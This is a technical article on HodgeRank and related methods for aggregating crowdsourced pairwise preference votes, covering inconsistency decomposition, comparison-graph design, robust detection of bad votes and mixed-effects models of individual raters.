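The squared margins of all 120 pairs add up to 56.9. The gradient component accounts for 47.7 and the residual for the other 9.3, so the inconsistency share is 16.3%. Some of that is noise, because 32 votes can't determine a margin exactly. If every vote had been random, the share would have been about 87.5%. On the log-odds scale, the share can't be computed without a correction, because the raters were unanimous on seven pairs.

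Part of the residual arises because margins cannot exceed 1. The scores predict larger margins for 14 of the 120 pairs, including a margin of 1.52 between versions 1 and 2. Those pairs account for only about 15% of the residual, so the limit on margins is not the main reason the votes are inconsistent.

The table also contains majority cycles. Raters preferred version 7 to version 9 by 18 votes to 14, version 9 to version 11 by 23 to 9, and version 11 to version 7 by 18 to 14. The curl around this triangle is 0.125 + 0.4375 + 0.125 = 0.69. HodgeRank puts the three in the order 9, 7, 11, which contradicts both of the 18 to 14 majorities.

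Of the 560 triangles in the full table, seven are majority cycles, and version 7 belongs to five of them. All seven cycles are fragile, because each contains a majority of 18 to 14 or closer and would disappear if two raters changed their votes on that pair. Two of the 120 pairs are tied, and the overall ranking contradicts only seven of the other 118 majorities.

### Removing pairs

For the thinning experiment, Xu and colleagues drew random subsets of the 120 pairs, ranging from 20% of the pairs to all of them, and computed the scores and the residual on the angular scale from each subset alone. They repeated the draw 100 times at each level and averaged the results over the ten videos. Each pair in a subset kept all 32 of its votes, so the experiment separates the effect of missing pairs from that of fewer votes per pair.

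With less than 25% of the pairs, the harmonic component made up more than half of the inconsistency. Above 70%, the harmonic component vanished, the total inconsistency share settled below 20%, and the ranking agreed closely with the one from the full data, with a Kendall's tau above 0.9. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.9 means they agree on 114 of the 120 pairs.

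The full data form a complete graph, which has no harmonic component, so the harmonic component in the thinned data came from the missing pairs. In the table, for example, raters preferred version 7 to 10, 10 to 13, 13 to 11, and 11 to 7, so these four pairs form a ring. Adding the two diagonals, 10 against 11 and 13 against 7, divides the ring into triangles.

| | Ring only (4 pairs) | With both diagonals (6 pairs) |
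|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency share | 88% | 54% |
| Curl component | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic component | 88% | 0% |
| Ranking | 7 and 10 tied, 13, 11 | 10, 13, 7, 11 |

Comparing the diagonals leaves only curl, as in the earlier five-item example. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a cyclic flow around a single triangle counts as curl if the analyst treats the triangle as filled and as harmonic otherwise.

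The graph's first Betti number is the number of independent loops that triangles don't fill. It is 1 for the ring and 0 once the diagonals are added. It depends only on which pairs raters compared. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* points out that it gives the dimension of the space in which harmonic inconsistency can occur, but doesn't measure how much harmonic inconsistency the votes contain.

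Counting cycles and triangles roughly explains the 25% mark. The table gives the number of independent cycles in a connected graph of 16 items and the average number of triangles when the pairs are chosen at random.

| Pairs compared | Share of all pairs | Independent cycles | Triangles, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 25% | 15 | 8 |
| 48 | 40% | 33 | 34 |
| 84 | 70% | 69 | 190 |
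| 120 | 100% | 105 | 560 |

A triangle can fill at most one independent loop. With 24 pairs, four triangles leave at least five of the nine loops unfilled, so if the inconsistency is spread evenly over the loops, more than half of it is harmonic. With 30 pairs, at least seven of the 15 loops remain unfilled. The number of triangles grows with the cube of the share of pairs compared and soon exceeds the number of loops, but many triangles overlap, so some loops remain unfilled even when well over 40% of pairs are compared.

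Xu and colleagues consider the harmonic component dangerous because it makes the winner depend on which pairs are compared. Each of the four versions in the ring loses exactly one comparison, so a version will rank first in a study that leaves out the comparison it loses. But omitting a comparison has the same effect on a majority cycle in a triangle, such as versions 7, 9 and 11, where the inconsistency is all curl. Filling a loop with triangles adds comparisons between the same items, so each pair has less influence on the scores, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

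### Separate pieces and weak links

Missing pairs can also damage the scores without showing up in the residual. The simplest case is a disconnected graph, because HodgeRank can compare two items only if a path of comparisons joins them.

The complete video dataset has this problem by design. No rater compared versions of different videos, so the graph of all 160 versions consists of ten disconnected pieces, and the scores sum to zero within each piece. A version of reference 1 with a score of 0.5 beat other versions of reference 1, but it may look worse than a version of reference 2 with a score of 0.1. A program can still sort all 160 scores into one list, and the inconsistency share does not detect this problem, because it only reflects loops within the pieces.

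Random thinning can cause the same problem. If a study picks 30 of the 120 pairs at random, the chance that at least one version has no comparisons is about one in seven. Xu and colleagues treat 25% of the pairs as enough to connect the graph "with high probability", which is somewhat optimistic for 16 items.

A graph can also be barely connected. Suppose raters compare all pairs within each of two groups of eight videos, but only one pair across the groups. If noise shifts that pair's edge value by 0.2, all eight scores in one group move by 0.2 relative to the other group. In a complete graph, the same error would move only two scores, by 0.0125 each. The error on the joining edge can't show up in the residual, because that edge isn't part of any loop and the scores fit it exactly.

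Algebraic connectivity, also known as the Fiedler value, measures how well a graph is protected against such errors. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, the matrix in the equation for the HodgeRank scores. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing.) Osting and colleagues use it to bound the effect of noise:

size of the change in scores ≤ size of the change in net wins / algebraic connectivity

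Here, the size of a set of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors all lie in the direction where the graph is most weakly connected. Typical errors distort the result less.

Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, list several properties of this eigenvalue. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected, and it never falls when raters add comparisons. Weak links also limit it, because for any division of the n items into two groups, the eigenvalue is at most n times the number of comparisons between the groups, divided by the product of the group sizes. For the two groups of eight joined by one pair, this limit is 16 × 1/(8 × 8) = 0.25. With one comparison on every pair, the eigenvalue would be 16.

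American college football has this structure because teams play mostly within their own conferences. Osting and colleagues argue that playing more games between conferences, without increasing the total, would make the sport's notoriously poor rankings more reliable. They also found that adding a small number of well-chosen comparisons to a set of Yahoo film ratings made the ranking significantly more informative, while adding the same number of random ones had no appreciable effect.

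### How many random pairs are enough

If a study picks pairs at random, random graph theory predicts when the comparison graph becomes connected and when triangles fill its loops. The standard model includes each pair independently with the same probability p, and the results describe what happens as the number of items n grows.

If each pair of n items is compared with probability p, the resulting random graph becomes connected around p = log n/n (natural logarithm), or about (n log n)/2 pairs. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found this threshold in 1959. Kahle (2013), in *Topology of random simplicial complexes*, explains that isolated items are the last obstacles to connection. Near the threshold, the graph consists of one giant piece and a few items that nobody has compared with anything. Exactly at the threshold, the chance that no item is isolated approaches only 37% as n grows. For 1,000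 items, the threshold is about 3,450 pairs, and a 95% chance of a connected graph takes about 4,900.

The triangles fill every loop only much later, around p = √(1.5 log n/n), as Kahle (2012) proved in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*. The last obstacles are pairs of items that raters compared with each other but never with a common third item. Such a pair belongs to no triangle, so any loop through it stays unfilled.

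| Items | All pairs | Pairs needed to connect the graph | Pairs needed to fill the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 21 (17%) | 61 (51%) |
| 100 | 4,950 | 228 (4.6%) | 1,300 (26%) |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,450 (0.7%) | 50,800 (10%) |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | 46,000 (0.1%) | 1.86 million (3.7%) |

Xu and colleagues say that on the order of n^(3/2) pairs are enough to fill the loops. They cite Kahle's *Topology of random clique complexes* for this figure, but the guarantee in that paper only begins at the order of n^(5/3) pairs. Kahle later proved a threshold much closer to their figure, higher only by a factor that grows with the square root of log n.

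For small studies, the formulas underestimate the share of pairs that must be compared. In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that the loops reliably vanished only above 70% of the pairs for 16 items, 50% for 32 and 40% for 64, whereas the formula gives 51%, 40% and 31%. With 16 items and 51% of the pairs, on average about one compared pair still belongs to no triangle.

Loops first appear much earlier, once the number of compared pairs exceeds about half the number of items. This is well before the graph is connected, so a study can find inconsistency in its data before it can rank all the items. The harmonic component can exist only after loops appear and before triangles have filled them all.

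These thresholds all assume random sampling, and a planned study can use far fewer pairs. Fifteen comparisons are enough to connect 16 items. To fill all the loops as well, the study can start with one compared pair and add items one at a time, with raters comparing each new item to two items that have already been compared with each other. Each new item then adds one loop and the triangle that fills it. This takes 2n − 3 pairs, which is 29 for 16 items and 1,997 for 1,000 items, where random sampling needs about 50,800. But this design doesn't guarantee stable scores. If raters always compare the new item with the latest two, the graph becomes a long chain, and with 16 items only three pairs connect the first eight to the last eight.

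Real studies may also choose some pairs more often than others. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) covers the case where each pair has its own probability of being chosen, as long as none is below some minimum p. The data can then be treated as a uniform random graph with probability p plus extra comparisons. Extra comparisons can't disconnect a graph or lower its algebraic connectivity, so guarantees about connectedness and algebraic connectivity carry over from the uniform case. The argument doesn't work for loops, because an extra pair can create a new loop that no triangle fills. It also fails when some pairs have no chance of being chosen, as in chatbot data, where raters compare only answers to the same prompt.

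### Random, balanced and greedy designs

Osting and colleagues show that in a large random graph, the algebraic connectivity is close to the number of comparisons for the least-compared item. Random sampling makes this number small because some items get few comparisons by chance. Their formula implies that the algebraic connectivity is only about 19% of the average number of comparisons per item with twice as many pairs as the connection threshold, and about 38% with four times as many.

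A balanced design gives every item the same number of comparisons, so no item gets fewer than the others by chance. Xu and colleagues repeated the thinning experiment with random balanced graphs. When less than about 40% of the pairs were sampled, the balanced samples had lower total inconsistency and gave rankings closer to the full-data ranking than the random samples did. Above that level, the difference soon became small.

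The balanced samples gave more accurate rankings even though the harmonic component made up a larger part of their inconsistency. That larger part is not surprising at the sparse end, since a graph in which every item has exactly two comparisons consists only of rings. As raters compare more pairs, the ranking improves and the harmonic component shrinks, but the balanced samples' better rankings count against the idea that the harmonic component is what spoils sparse rankings. Covering the items evenly seems to matter more for the ranking than filling loops.

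Balanced sampling also needed fewer pairs than random sampling to fill the loops. For 16 items, the loops vanished above nine comparisons per item, or 72 pairs, compared with 84 pairs for random sampling. The difference may be less than 12 pairs, because the next balanced design has ten comparisons per item and uses 80 pairs.

In both thinning experiments, all 32 rounds kept the same pairs. When Xu and colleagues instead drew a new set of pairs for each round, the choice of design hardly mattered. Kendall's tau averaged 0.954 for both designs, the inconsistency share was about 19% for both, and the harmonic component was always zero. Because different rounds cover different pairs, a few votes are enough to cover most of them. Only 4% of the votes on one video, about 154 out of 3,840, typically cover 75% of its pairs. A study with a fixed budget can therefore avoid most unfilled loops by showing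 different pairs to different raters. However, each pair then gets fewer votes and its edge value becomes noisier, which probably explains why the inconsistency share rose from 16% in the full data to 19%.

The greedy design picks pairs one at a time to raise the algebraic connectivity as fast as possible. The eigenvector for the algebraic connectivity assigns a number to each item, and the design adds the pair whose numbers are furthest apart. In the example with two groups of eight, the numbers are positive in one group and negative in the other, so the design picks another pair across the weak link. The design doesn't use the votes, so researchers can plan all the pairs before the study begins.

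Osting and colleagues compared the greedy rule with two kinds of random sampling on the same video votes. Sampling without replacement doesn't repeat a pair until raters have covered every pair, while sampling with replacement may repeat one at any time. The greedy rule gave the most accurate scores when the graph was sparse, and sampling without replacement caught up as the number of pairs grew. In a small study, repeats substantially lower the graph's algebraic connectivity. For 60 comparisons among 16 items, their approximation gives about 3.3 without replacement and 1.8 with replacement.

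For small studies, they recommend the greedy rule for roughly the first half of the pairs, then random sampling without replacement. For very large studies, they recommend sampling with replacement, because the differences between the designs shrink as n grows and the greedy rule requires much more computation. Random sampling also lets many raters work at once without coordination.

In *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues use the votes already collected to choose the next pair to compare. They select the pair whose next vote should, on average, change the estimated scores the most. On the video data, this method did slightly better than the greedy rule, and both beat random sampling. Both also narrowed the range in which the graph has unfilled loops. But the vote-based method is more sensitive to bad votes, and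 the greedy rule sometimes did better when such votes came early.

In simulations, the vote-based method gave most of its votes to pairs with nearly equal scores. This is sensible for ranking, since a few votes are enough to order a pair whose scores are far apart. But close pairs add little to the gradient component, while their noise still adds to the residual. The inconsistency share should therefore be higher than in a study with equal votes on every pair, even if the raters are equally consistent.

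## Image quality judgements: picking out single bad votes

Xu and colleagues gave no exact rule for the video votes they discarded. Studies that recruit raters online need one because nobody supervises the raters, and some click at random out of boredom or to collect the payment. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2013) proposed a rule called robust HodgeRank in *Robust Evaluation for Quality of Experience in Crowdsourcing*. It judges votes one by one, looking for a small number that account for much of the cyclic residual.

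A simpler rule would discard the minority vote on each pair. Fu (2015) objects in *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* that this takes many votes per pair and can't detect votes that upset the overall ranking. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but only three raters compare A with C, and two of them carelessly pick C. Those two votes are the majority on that pair, so we can detect them only by using the votes on the other pairs.

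### An error term for every vote

HodgeRank minimises squared differences, so a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to its distance from them. A few wild votes can therefore move the scores of the items they involve, and through those the scores of other items. Robust HodgeRank gives each vote v an error term e(v) and chooses the scores and errors together. It minimises

sum over votes v of ½ · (Y(v) − (s(i) − s(j)) − e(v))² + λ · |e(v)|

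Here Y(v) is +1 if the rater preferred i to j and −1 otherwise. Without the second term, the errors could account for every disagreement and the scores would be meaningless. The penalty λ penalizes each nonzero error, so most errors are exactly zero. Statisticians call this technique the LASSO.

For fixed scores, the best errors are easy to find. Let r be the difference between a vote and the score gap, Y(v) − (s(i) − s(j)). If r is no larger than λ in absolute value, the best error is zero. Otherwise, it is r moved towards zero by λ. Putting these errors back into the formula gives the cost of each vote:

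- r²/2 if |r| is at most λ;
- λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| is larger.

This is Huber's loss, a standard tool in robust statistics. A vote's influence on the scores grows with its distance from the fitted value until that distance reaches λ, and then stays constant.

The Hodge decomposition splits the problem into two steps. For any choice of errors e, the best scores are the HodgeRank scores of the corrected votes Y − e, and the residual is cyclic. The first step chooses the errors to balance a smaller cyclic residual against the penalty on the errors. The second step fits the scores to the corrected votes. Each vote has its own edge, so two opposite votes on the same pair form a loop. Their disagreement therefore counts as cyclic, whereas pooling the votes would hide it.

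The penalty also shrinks every error by λ, which leaves part of each bad vote's influence in the scores. Xu and colleagues therefore use the errors only to identify suspect votes, then delete those votes and refit the scores.

With a very large λ, the method flags nothing. As λ falls, the errors become nonzero one after another, which ranks the votes from most to least suspect. Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from the fit. Xu and colleagues found that this worked only when outliers were few and large. On votes of +1 and −1, cross-validation tended to flag either every outlier or none, so in the image study they flagged a fixed share of about 5%.

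*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2021) adds Linearized Bregman Iteration, which avoids most of the shrinkage without a separate refit. The method adds up each vote's mismatch over many small steps. A vote's estimated error stays at zero until this running total passes a threshold, after which it can grow to nearly its full size. The analyst has to stop before ordinary noise passes the threshold too. The method also handles much larger problems. In a test with 346,737 brightness comparisons among 29,322 pixels, with a tenth of the comparisons corrupted, the LASSO programs failed to run. Linearized Bregman Iteration cut the error of the reconstructed picture from 1.66% under least squares to 0.17%.

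### Which votes the method can flag

When votes are +1 or −1 and item i scores g above item j, a vote for i differs from the score gap by |1 − g| and a vote for j differs from it by 1 + g. As long as the gap is below 2, setting λ to 1 flags every vote against the ranking as suspect and no others. A higher λ flags only the votes that contradict larger gaps.

All votes for the same side of the same pair differ from the ranking's prediction by the same amount, so the method flags either all of them or none. It cannot distinguish a careful rater from a careless one who made the same choice. A rater who clicks at random agrees with the ranking about half the time, and the method keeps those votes.

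Bad votes are provably detectable under three conditions, which concern the trace that an error on each vote leaves in the cyclic residual:

- The traces of the bad votes must be distinct enough to separate.
- No good vote's trace may look too much like a combination of the bad votes' traces.
- Each error must be large compared with the random noise. The required size falls roughly as √(log m / l), where m is the number of votes and l the number of independent cycles.

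If the first two conditions hold and λ is chosen suitably, the method flags no good votes, with a probability of at least 1 − 2/m. If the third also holds, it finds all the bad votes too. Large random comparison graphs usually satisfy the second condition, but when it fails, the chance of flagging only bad votes drops below one half. The third condition is harder for votes to meet because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a value that can only be +1 or −1 can't be very far from the scores.

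They also tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew which ones were bad. They put 16 items in a random order, generated votes that followed the order, and reversed some of them. The table gives the chance that a reversed vote looks more suspect than an unaltered one, averaged over 20 runs.

| Share of votes reversed | 1,000 votes | 5,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 25% | 0.992 | 0.999 |
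| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

At 50% the votes are random, and no method could do better. Above 50%, they would support the reverse order, and the method would flag the correct votes as bad.

Bad votes are much easier to pick out in the simulation than in real data. Every unaltered vote in the simulation followed the true order, even between neighbouring items, so every vote against the order was an error. Real raters often disagree honestly about items that are close in quality.

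### Image 2 against image 10

For the image study, 186 raters made 23,097 comparisons over the internet. The 15 reference pictures came from two public collections, LIVE and IVC, and each had 15 distorted versions. That makes 1,800 possible pairs, with an average of about 13 votes per pair. The votes were spread unevenly. On reference 10, a picture of fruit, pairs received from 4 to 20 votes.

Reference 10 has 1,462 votes. Two of its versions, images 2 and 10, had almost equal scores. Of the 11 raters who compared them directly, 7 preferred image 10 and 4 preferred image 2.

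| Method | Image 10 | Image 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HodgeRank | 0.347 | 0.304 | Image 10 |
| Huber's loss | 0.337 | 0.311 | Image 10 |
| Flagged votes deleted, then HodgeRank | 0.270 | 0.286 | Image 2 |
| Linearized Bregman Iteration | 0.277 | 0.312 | Image 2 |

To find out which order was right, Xu and colleagues asked 20 more people to compare the two images carefully in a controlled lab test. Of these, 80% preferred image 2, the choice of the original minority. Xu and colleagues conclude that votes on other pairs can decide a close comparison with far less data than a direct majority vote needs.

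The method kept the seven votes for image 10 over image 2 because the gap between the two images was too small for either side's votes to look suspect. Deleting 70 votes on other pairs, 4.8% of the total, reproduces the published scores. Nine of those votes favoured image 10, five over image 1 (the best version) and four over image 6 (the second best), while one went against it. Image 2 lost eight favourable votes and four unfavourable ones. The deletions lowered image 10's score by 0.077 and image 2's by 0.019, which was just enough to reverse their order.

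All 70 deleted votes came from the losing side of their pair, but not all of them look like mistakes. Raters preferred image 9 to image 2 by only 6 votes to 5, and the method deleted all 5 votes for image 2.

Xu and colleagues explain the disagreement by what raters pay attention to. Image 2 is blurred, which bothers people who look at the foreground. Image 10 has blocky patches in the background, which people notice when they look at the whole picture. They think the laboratory result suggests that most people judge the whole picture. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they report no measurements of where raters looked.

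The follow-up is good evidence that laboratory raters preferred image 2. If their opinion were evenly split, the chance of 16 or more out of 20 choosing it would be less than 1%. The follow-up is weaker evidence that the online raters had made mistakes. If 80% of online raters also preferred image 2, the chance of it getting four or fewer of 11 votes would be only about 0.2%, so the two groups probably judged differently, perhaps because the laboratory raters took more care or had better viewing conditions.

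This is also the only pair for which they collected new votes. Their other example from reference 10 is images 3 and 14. HodgeRank put image 14 slightly ahead, while robust HodgeRank put image 3 ahead, in agreement with a direct vote of 9 to 6. They treat this agreement with the majority as a sign that the method works, but they also treat its disagreement with the majority on images 2 and 10 as a success. The laboratory votes justify this for images 2 and 10, but without similar votes on other pairs it is impossible to say how often the method corrects a majority and how often it wrongly overrules one.

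### Errors and minority opinions

Nobody knows which of the other flagged votes were bad. Xu and colleagues inspected them and judged them reasonable outliers because they contradicted large gaps in the scores. But the method flags votes for that same reason, so the inspection can't confirm that they were mistakes.

If the explanation about foreground and background is right, some votes against the ranking are sincere. Xu and colleagues note that disagreement caused by noise fades as votes accumulate, but disagreement caused by different criteria persists. Suppose 30% of raters judge the foreground and prefer one image, while the other 70% judge the whole picture and prefer another. If the ranking follows the 70%, setting λ to 1 deletes all of the minority's votes, however many raters take part.

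*Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (Xu, Yan and Yao, 2014) introduced a faster version of the method that does not require choosing how many votes to flag. The algorithm deletes the worst-fitting votes, refits the scores, and repeats with more deletions until the number of deleted votes equals the number of votes against the current ranking. It ran up to 190 times faster than the LASSO and found outliers about as well in simulations.

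The algorithm deleted 716 of the 3,840 votes (18.65%) for reference 1 in the video study. (The paper prints 761, but the percentage and the vote table both give 716.) These are all the votes that contradict the final ranking. On five pairs, the deleted votes were the majority. For example, raters preferred version 7 to version 10 by 21 votes to 11, and the algorithm deleted the 21.

After these deletions, the remaining votes on every pair are unanimous, but the inconsistency share on the margin scale rises from 16.3% to about 27%. Every margin is now 1, as it would be for a consistent judge who votes once on each pair, so the votes no longer show how strong each preference was.

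Basketball gives an example of outliers that are not errors. Among the 1,230 games of the 2010–11 NBA season, the method's top thirteen outliers included four heavy losses by the Atlanta Hawks, one by 100 points to 59. Deleting the thirteen games moved the Hawks from 18th to 15th, even though those four results were surprising but correctly recorded.

### Checking each rater's triangles

*Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, uses an older test that checks whether each rater's own choices are consistent, without comparing raters with one another. In its studies of sound and video, 388 raters completed 1,094 sessions. In a typical session, a rater compared all 15 pairs of six clips.

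Like Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, their transitivity satisfaction rate depends on how many of a rater's triangles are circular. It divides the number of times the transitivity rule holds by the number of times it applies. In a consistent triangle the rule applies once and holds. In a circular triangle it applies three times, once from each starting point, and always fails. Six clips form 20 triangles, so a session with T circular ones scores

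(20 − T) / (20 + 2T)

Random clicking produces five circular triangles on average, which gives a rate of 0.5. This is consistent with the untrustworthy sessions in the data, which clustered around 0.4 to 0.5. Wu and colleagues accept a session only if its rate is above 0.75, which allows one circular triangle but not two. Someone who clicks at random will pass about one time in twenty.

The image study had too little data per rater for the transitivity satisfaction rate, which requires each rater to judge all or most of the pairs. The average rater judged 124 of the 1,800 pairs. If those pairs were spread at random, they would complete only about three of the 8,400 possible triangles. Robust HodgeRank can use such data because it combines votes from different raters. The transitivity satisfaction rate also accepts or rejects whole sessions, so one bad click in an otherwise careful session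 stays in the data.

The older test has the advantage of not penalizing sincere raters who disagree with the majority. A rater who consistently judges the foreground can score a perfect 1 even if everyone else judges the whole picture. But a rater who deliberately picks the worse clip every time can also score 1. To catch these cheats, Wu and colleagues compare each rater's answers on the five clearest pairs with the consensus. When setting the 0.75 threshold, they had also used this comparison, together with the time raters took over their last two decisions, to label sessions as trustworthy or not.

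## Photographs, images and colleges: which raters disagree

The HodgeRank residual measures only how well the pooled votes on different pairs fit together. It can be zero even when raters disagree sharply, and a large residual can come from raters who are each perfectly consistent. To find out who disagrees, an analyst needs the individual votes and a record of who cast them.

### What averaging hides

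For any set of scores, the misfit between the votes and the score gaps splits into two sums:

sum over votes of (vote − score gap)² = sum over votes of (vote − pair average)² + sum over pairs of w · (pair average − score gap)²

Here w is the number of votes on the pair. The split is exact because the deviations of a pair's votes from their average sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel. On the right, the sum over votes measures disagreement within pairs. With the best-fitting scores, the sum over pairs is the squared size of the cyclic residual.

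Only the sum over pairs depends on the scores, so Jiang and colleagues can fit the weighted averages instead of every vote and get the same solution. This saves work, but it also means that disagreement within pairs does not change the scores or the residual if the averages stay the same.

Pooling votes can hide a lot of disagreement within pairs. For reference 1 in the video study, the scores account for 39.7% of the squared size of the individual votes, the cyclic residual for 7.7%, and disagreement within pairs for the other 52.6%. The inconsistency share of 16.3% in the pooled data leaves out the disagreement within pairs.

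Xu and colleagues extended the Hodge decomposition to individual votes in their work on choosing the next pair to compare. Their version has a separate component for disagreement between votes on the same pair, orthogonal to the other components.

Suppose half the raters give films A, B and C 5, 4 and 1 stars, and the other half give them 1, 3 and 5 stars. The average ratings are 3, 3.5 and 3, so on the star-difference scale B is half a star ahead of both A and C, which are level. These differences sum to zero around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, so the residual is zero. But half the raters put A four stars above C, and the other half put it four stars below. Disagreement between raters about the same pair accounts for 98% of the sum of their squared star differences.

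On this scale, complete ratings always leave a residual of zero, so an inconsistency share of 0% is compatible with any amount of disagreement.

Coding votes as +1 and −1 hides disagreement in a similar way. If 20 raters all rank three items in the order A, B, C, the inconsistency share on the margin scale is 11%, the same as for one consistent judge. If five of them reverse their ranking, every margin falls from 1 to 0.5, but the share is still 11%.

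### Cycles from consistent raters

The three raters in Condorcet's paradox show the opposite problem. They rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Whether their cycle appears, and how large it is, depends on what the study asks them to do.

| Task | Value of A over B, B over C, C over A | Disagreement within pairs | Cyclic residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater gives all three items 3, 2 and 1 stars | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0% |
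| Each rater votes on all three pairs | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 89% | 11% |
| Each rater votes on one pair: the first on A and B, the second on B and C, the third on C and A | 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the squared size of the individual judgements. The scores explain nothing in any of the three cases. With star ratings, the disagreements cancel, so the pooled data look as if the raters were indifferent. With votes on every pair, the inconsistency share of the pooled data is 100%, but the cycle is only a ninth of the total misfit. When each rater judges a different pair, the same opinions produce a cycle with no disagreement on any pair.

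When every rater votes on every pair, a majority cycle requires a particular mix of opinions. If a large number of raters ranked three items at random, a majority cycle would appear only about 9% of the time. Cycles that arise because raters judge different pairs are harder to avoid in crowdsourcing, since few raters have time to judge every pair. Customers with consistent ratings produced a residual in the Netflix data in this second way.

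### Lasting disagreement or noise

Disagreement within pairs includes noise as well as differences in taste. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous votes can't separate the two. An even split on a pair could mean that every rater chose at random, or that half the raters firmly prefer one item and half the other. It could also mean that all the raters would have declared a tie if the study had allowed one. All three cases produce the same votes, so collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish them.

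Asking the same rater twice helps separate noise from lasting disagreement between raters. Suppose 75% of votes favour A over B. Two votes from different raters then disagree 37.5% of the time. If raters also change their own answers 37.5% of the time, the disagreement is all noise, and if they never change their answers, it is all lasting. In general, the gap between the two rates is half the variance of the raters' lasting preferences, measured on a scale from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). This assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once their lasting preference is accounted for, so raters who remember and repeat their first answer will seem more decided than they are. To detect hidden ties, a study has to let raters abstain.

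*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit for reward models. Without information about who cast which vote, no M-estimator can reliably recover how much raters' preferences vary, even from unlimited data. M-estimators include least squares and maximum likelihood, the usual ways of fitting scores.

Most crowdsourced datasets contain few repeated questions, but many record who cast each vote. An analyst can then use a rater's votes on other pairs in place of repeats, if the rater's preferences follow a consistent set of scores.

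### A term for every rater

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, make this assumption. They model the vote of rater u on items i and j, with i on the left of the screen, as

vote = (s(i) + d(u, i)) − (s(j) + d(u, j)) + b(u) + noise

The scores s are common to all raters, and d(u, i) is rater u's personal deviation from the common score of item i. The bias b(u) is positive if rater u tends to click on the left and negative if they tend to click on the right. In statistics, a "mixed-effects" model combines effects common to everyone with effects that vary from person to person.

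The bias keeps its sign when the two items swap places, so, unlike a preference, it is not part of an edge flow. If the left-right order of each pair is random, the bias mostly averages out of the pooled edge values but makes them noisier. If one item of a pair always appears on the left, the bias looks like a preference for that item.

The model has far too many terms to fit by least squares alone. With 261 colleges and 340 raters, as in one of the datasets below, there are 89,080 personal terms for only 8,823 votes. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that most raters follow the common scores and have no position bias. They add a penalty for nonzero personal terms:

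sum over raters of |b(u)| + sum over raters of √(sum over items of d(u, i)²)

The square root makes a rater's deviations zero or nonzero as a group, so the model gives a rater either a full set of personal scores or none.

Linearized Bregman Iteration, which Xu's group also used to flag individual bad votes, fits the model step by step. It starts from the ordinary HodgeRank scores with every personal term at zero. It then adds personal terms for one rater after another, beginning with those who differ strongly from the common scores and have cast many votes. Cross-validation determines when to stop.

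### Three datasets

Xu and colleagues tested the model on three sets of votes:

- 94 volunteers judged which of two people in photographs was older. There were 30 photographs and 14,011 votes.
- 342 raters cast 52,043 votes on distorted versions of 15 reference pictures, as in the earlier image study. The published results are for reference 1.
- 340 raters from various countries chose the more attractive of two universities. There were 261 universities and 8,823 votes.

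The table shows each model's average test error on each dataset over 20 random splits, with 70% of the votes used for fitting and the other 30% for testing.

| Dataset | HodgeRank | Mixed-effects HodgeRank | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 0.572 | 0.446 | 22% |
| Image quality, reference 1 | 0.514 | 0.324 | 37% |
| Colleges | 0.822 | 0.720 | 12% |

Xu and colleagues don't define the test error, but it is almost certainly the mean squared difference between the prediction and a vote of +1 or −1. It can't be the share of wrong predictions, because a model wrong 82% of the time would do better by reversing every answer. Their simulation also fits this reading. They added noise with a variance of 0.09 to the simulated votes, so even the true scores would have a mean squared error of 0.09, and their model's error was 0.095.

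Predicting zero for every pair gives an error of 1 on this scale, so an error of 0.822 means the common scores explain only about 18% of the squared size of the college votes. Much of the rest may be impossible to predict. For example, if a rater would choose the same college three times out of four, even the best possible prediction would have an error of 0.75 on that pair, on average.

*From Social to Individuals*, the 2018 follow-up by Xu, Xiong and colleagues, reports the share of votes that a model predicts wrongly, which is an easier error measure to interpret. It also adds a version with the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function.

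| Votes predicted wrongly | HodgeRank | Mixed-effects, linear | Mixed-effects, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality, reference 1 | 18.7% | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Colleges | 31.1% | 26.7% | 25.6% |

Both papers conclude that the personal terms improve the predictions. But they compare HodgeRank only with the full model, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from personal taste and how much from position bias.

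### The default left button

On reference 1, several raters clicked the left image every time, one of them 96 times, another 90 and another 77. Xu and colleagues then checked the crowdsourcing platform and found that the left button was the default choice, so lazy raters could finish the task without looking at the images.

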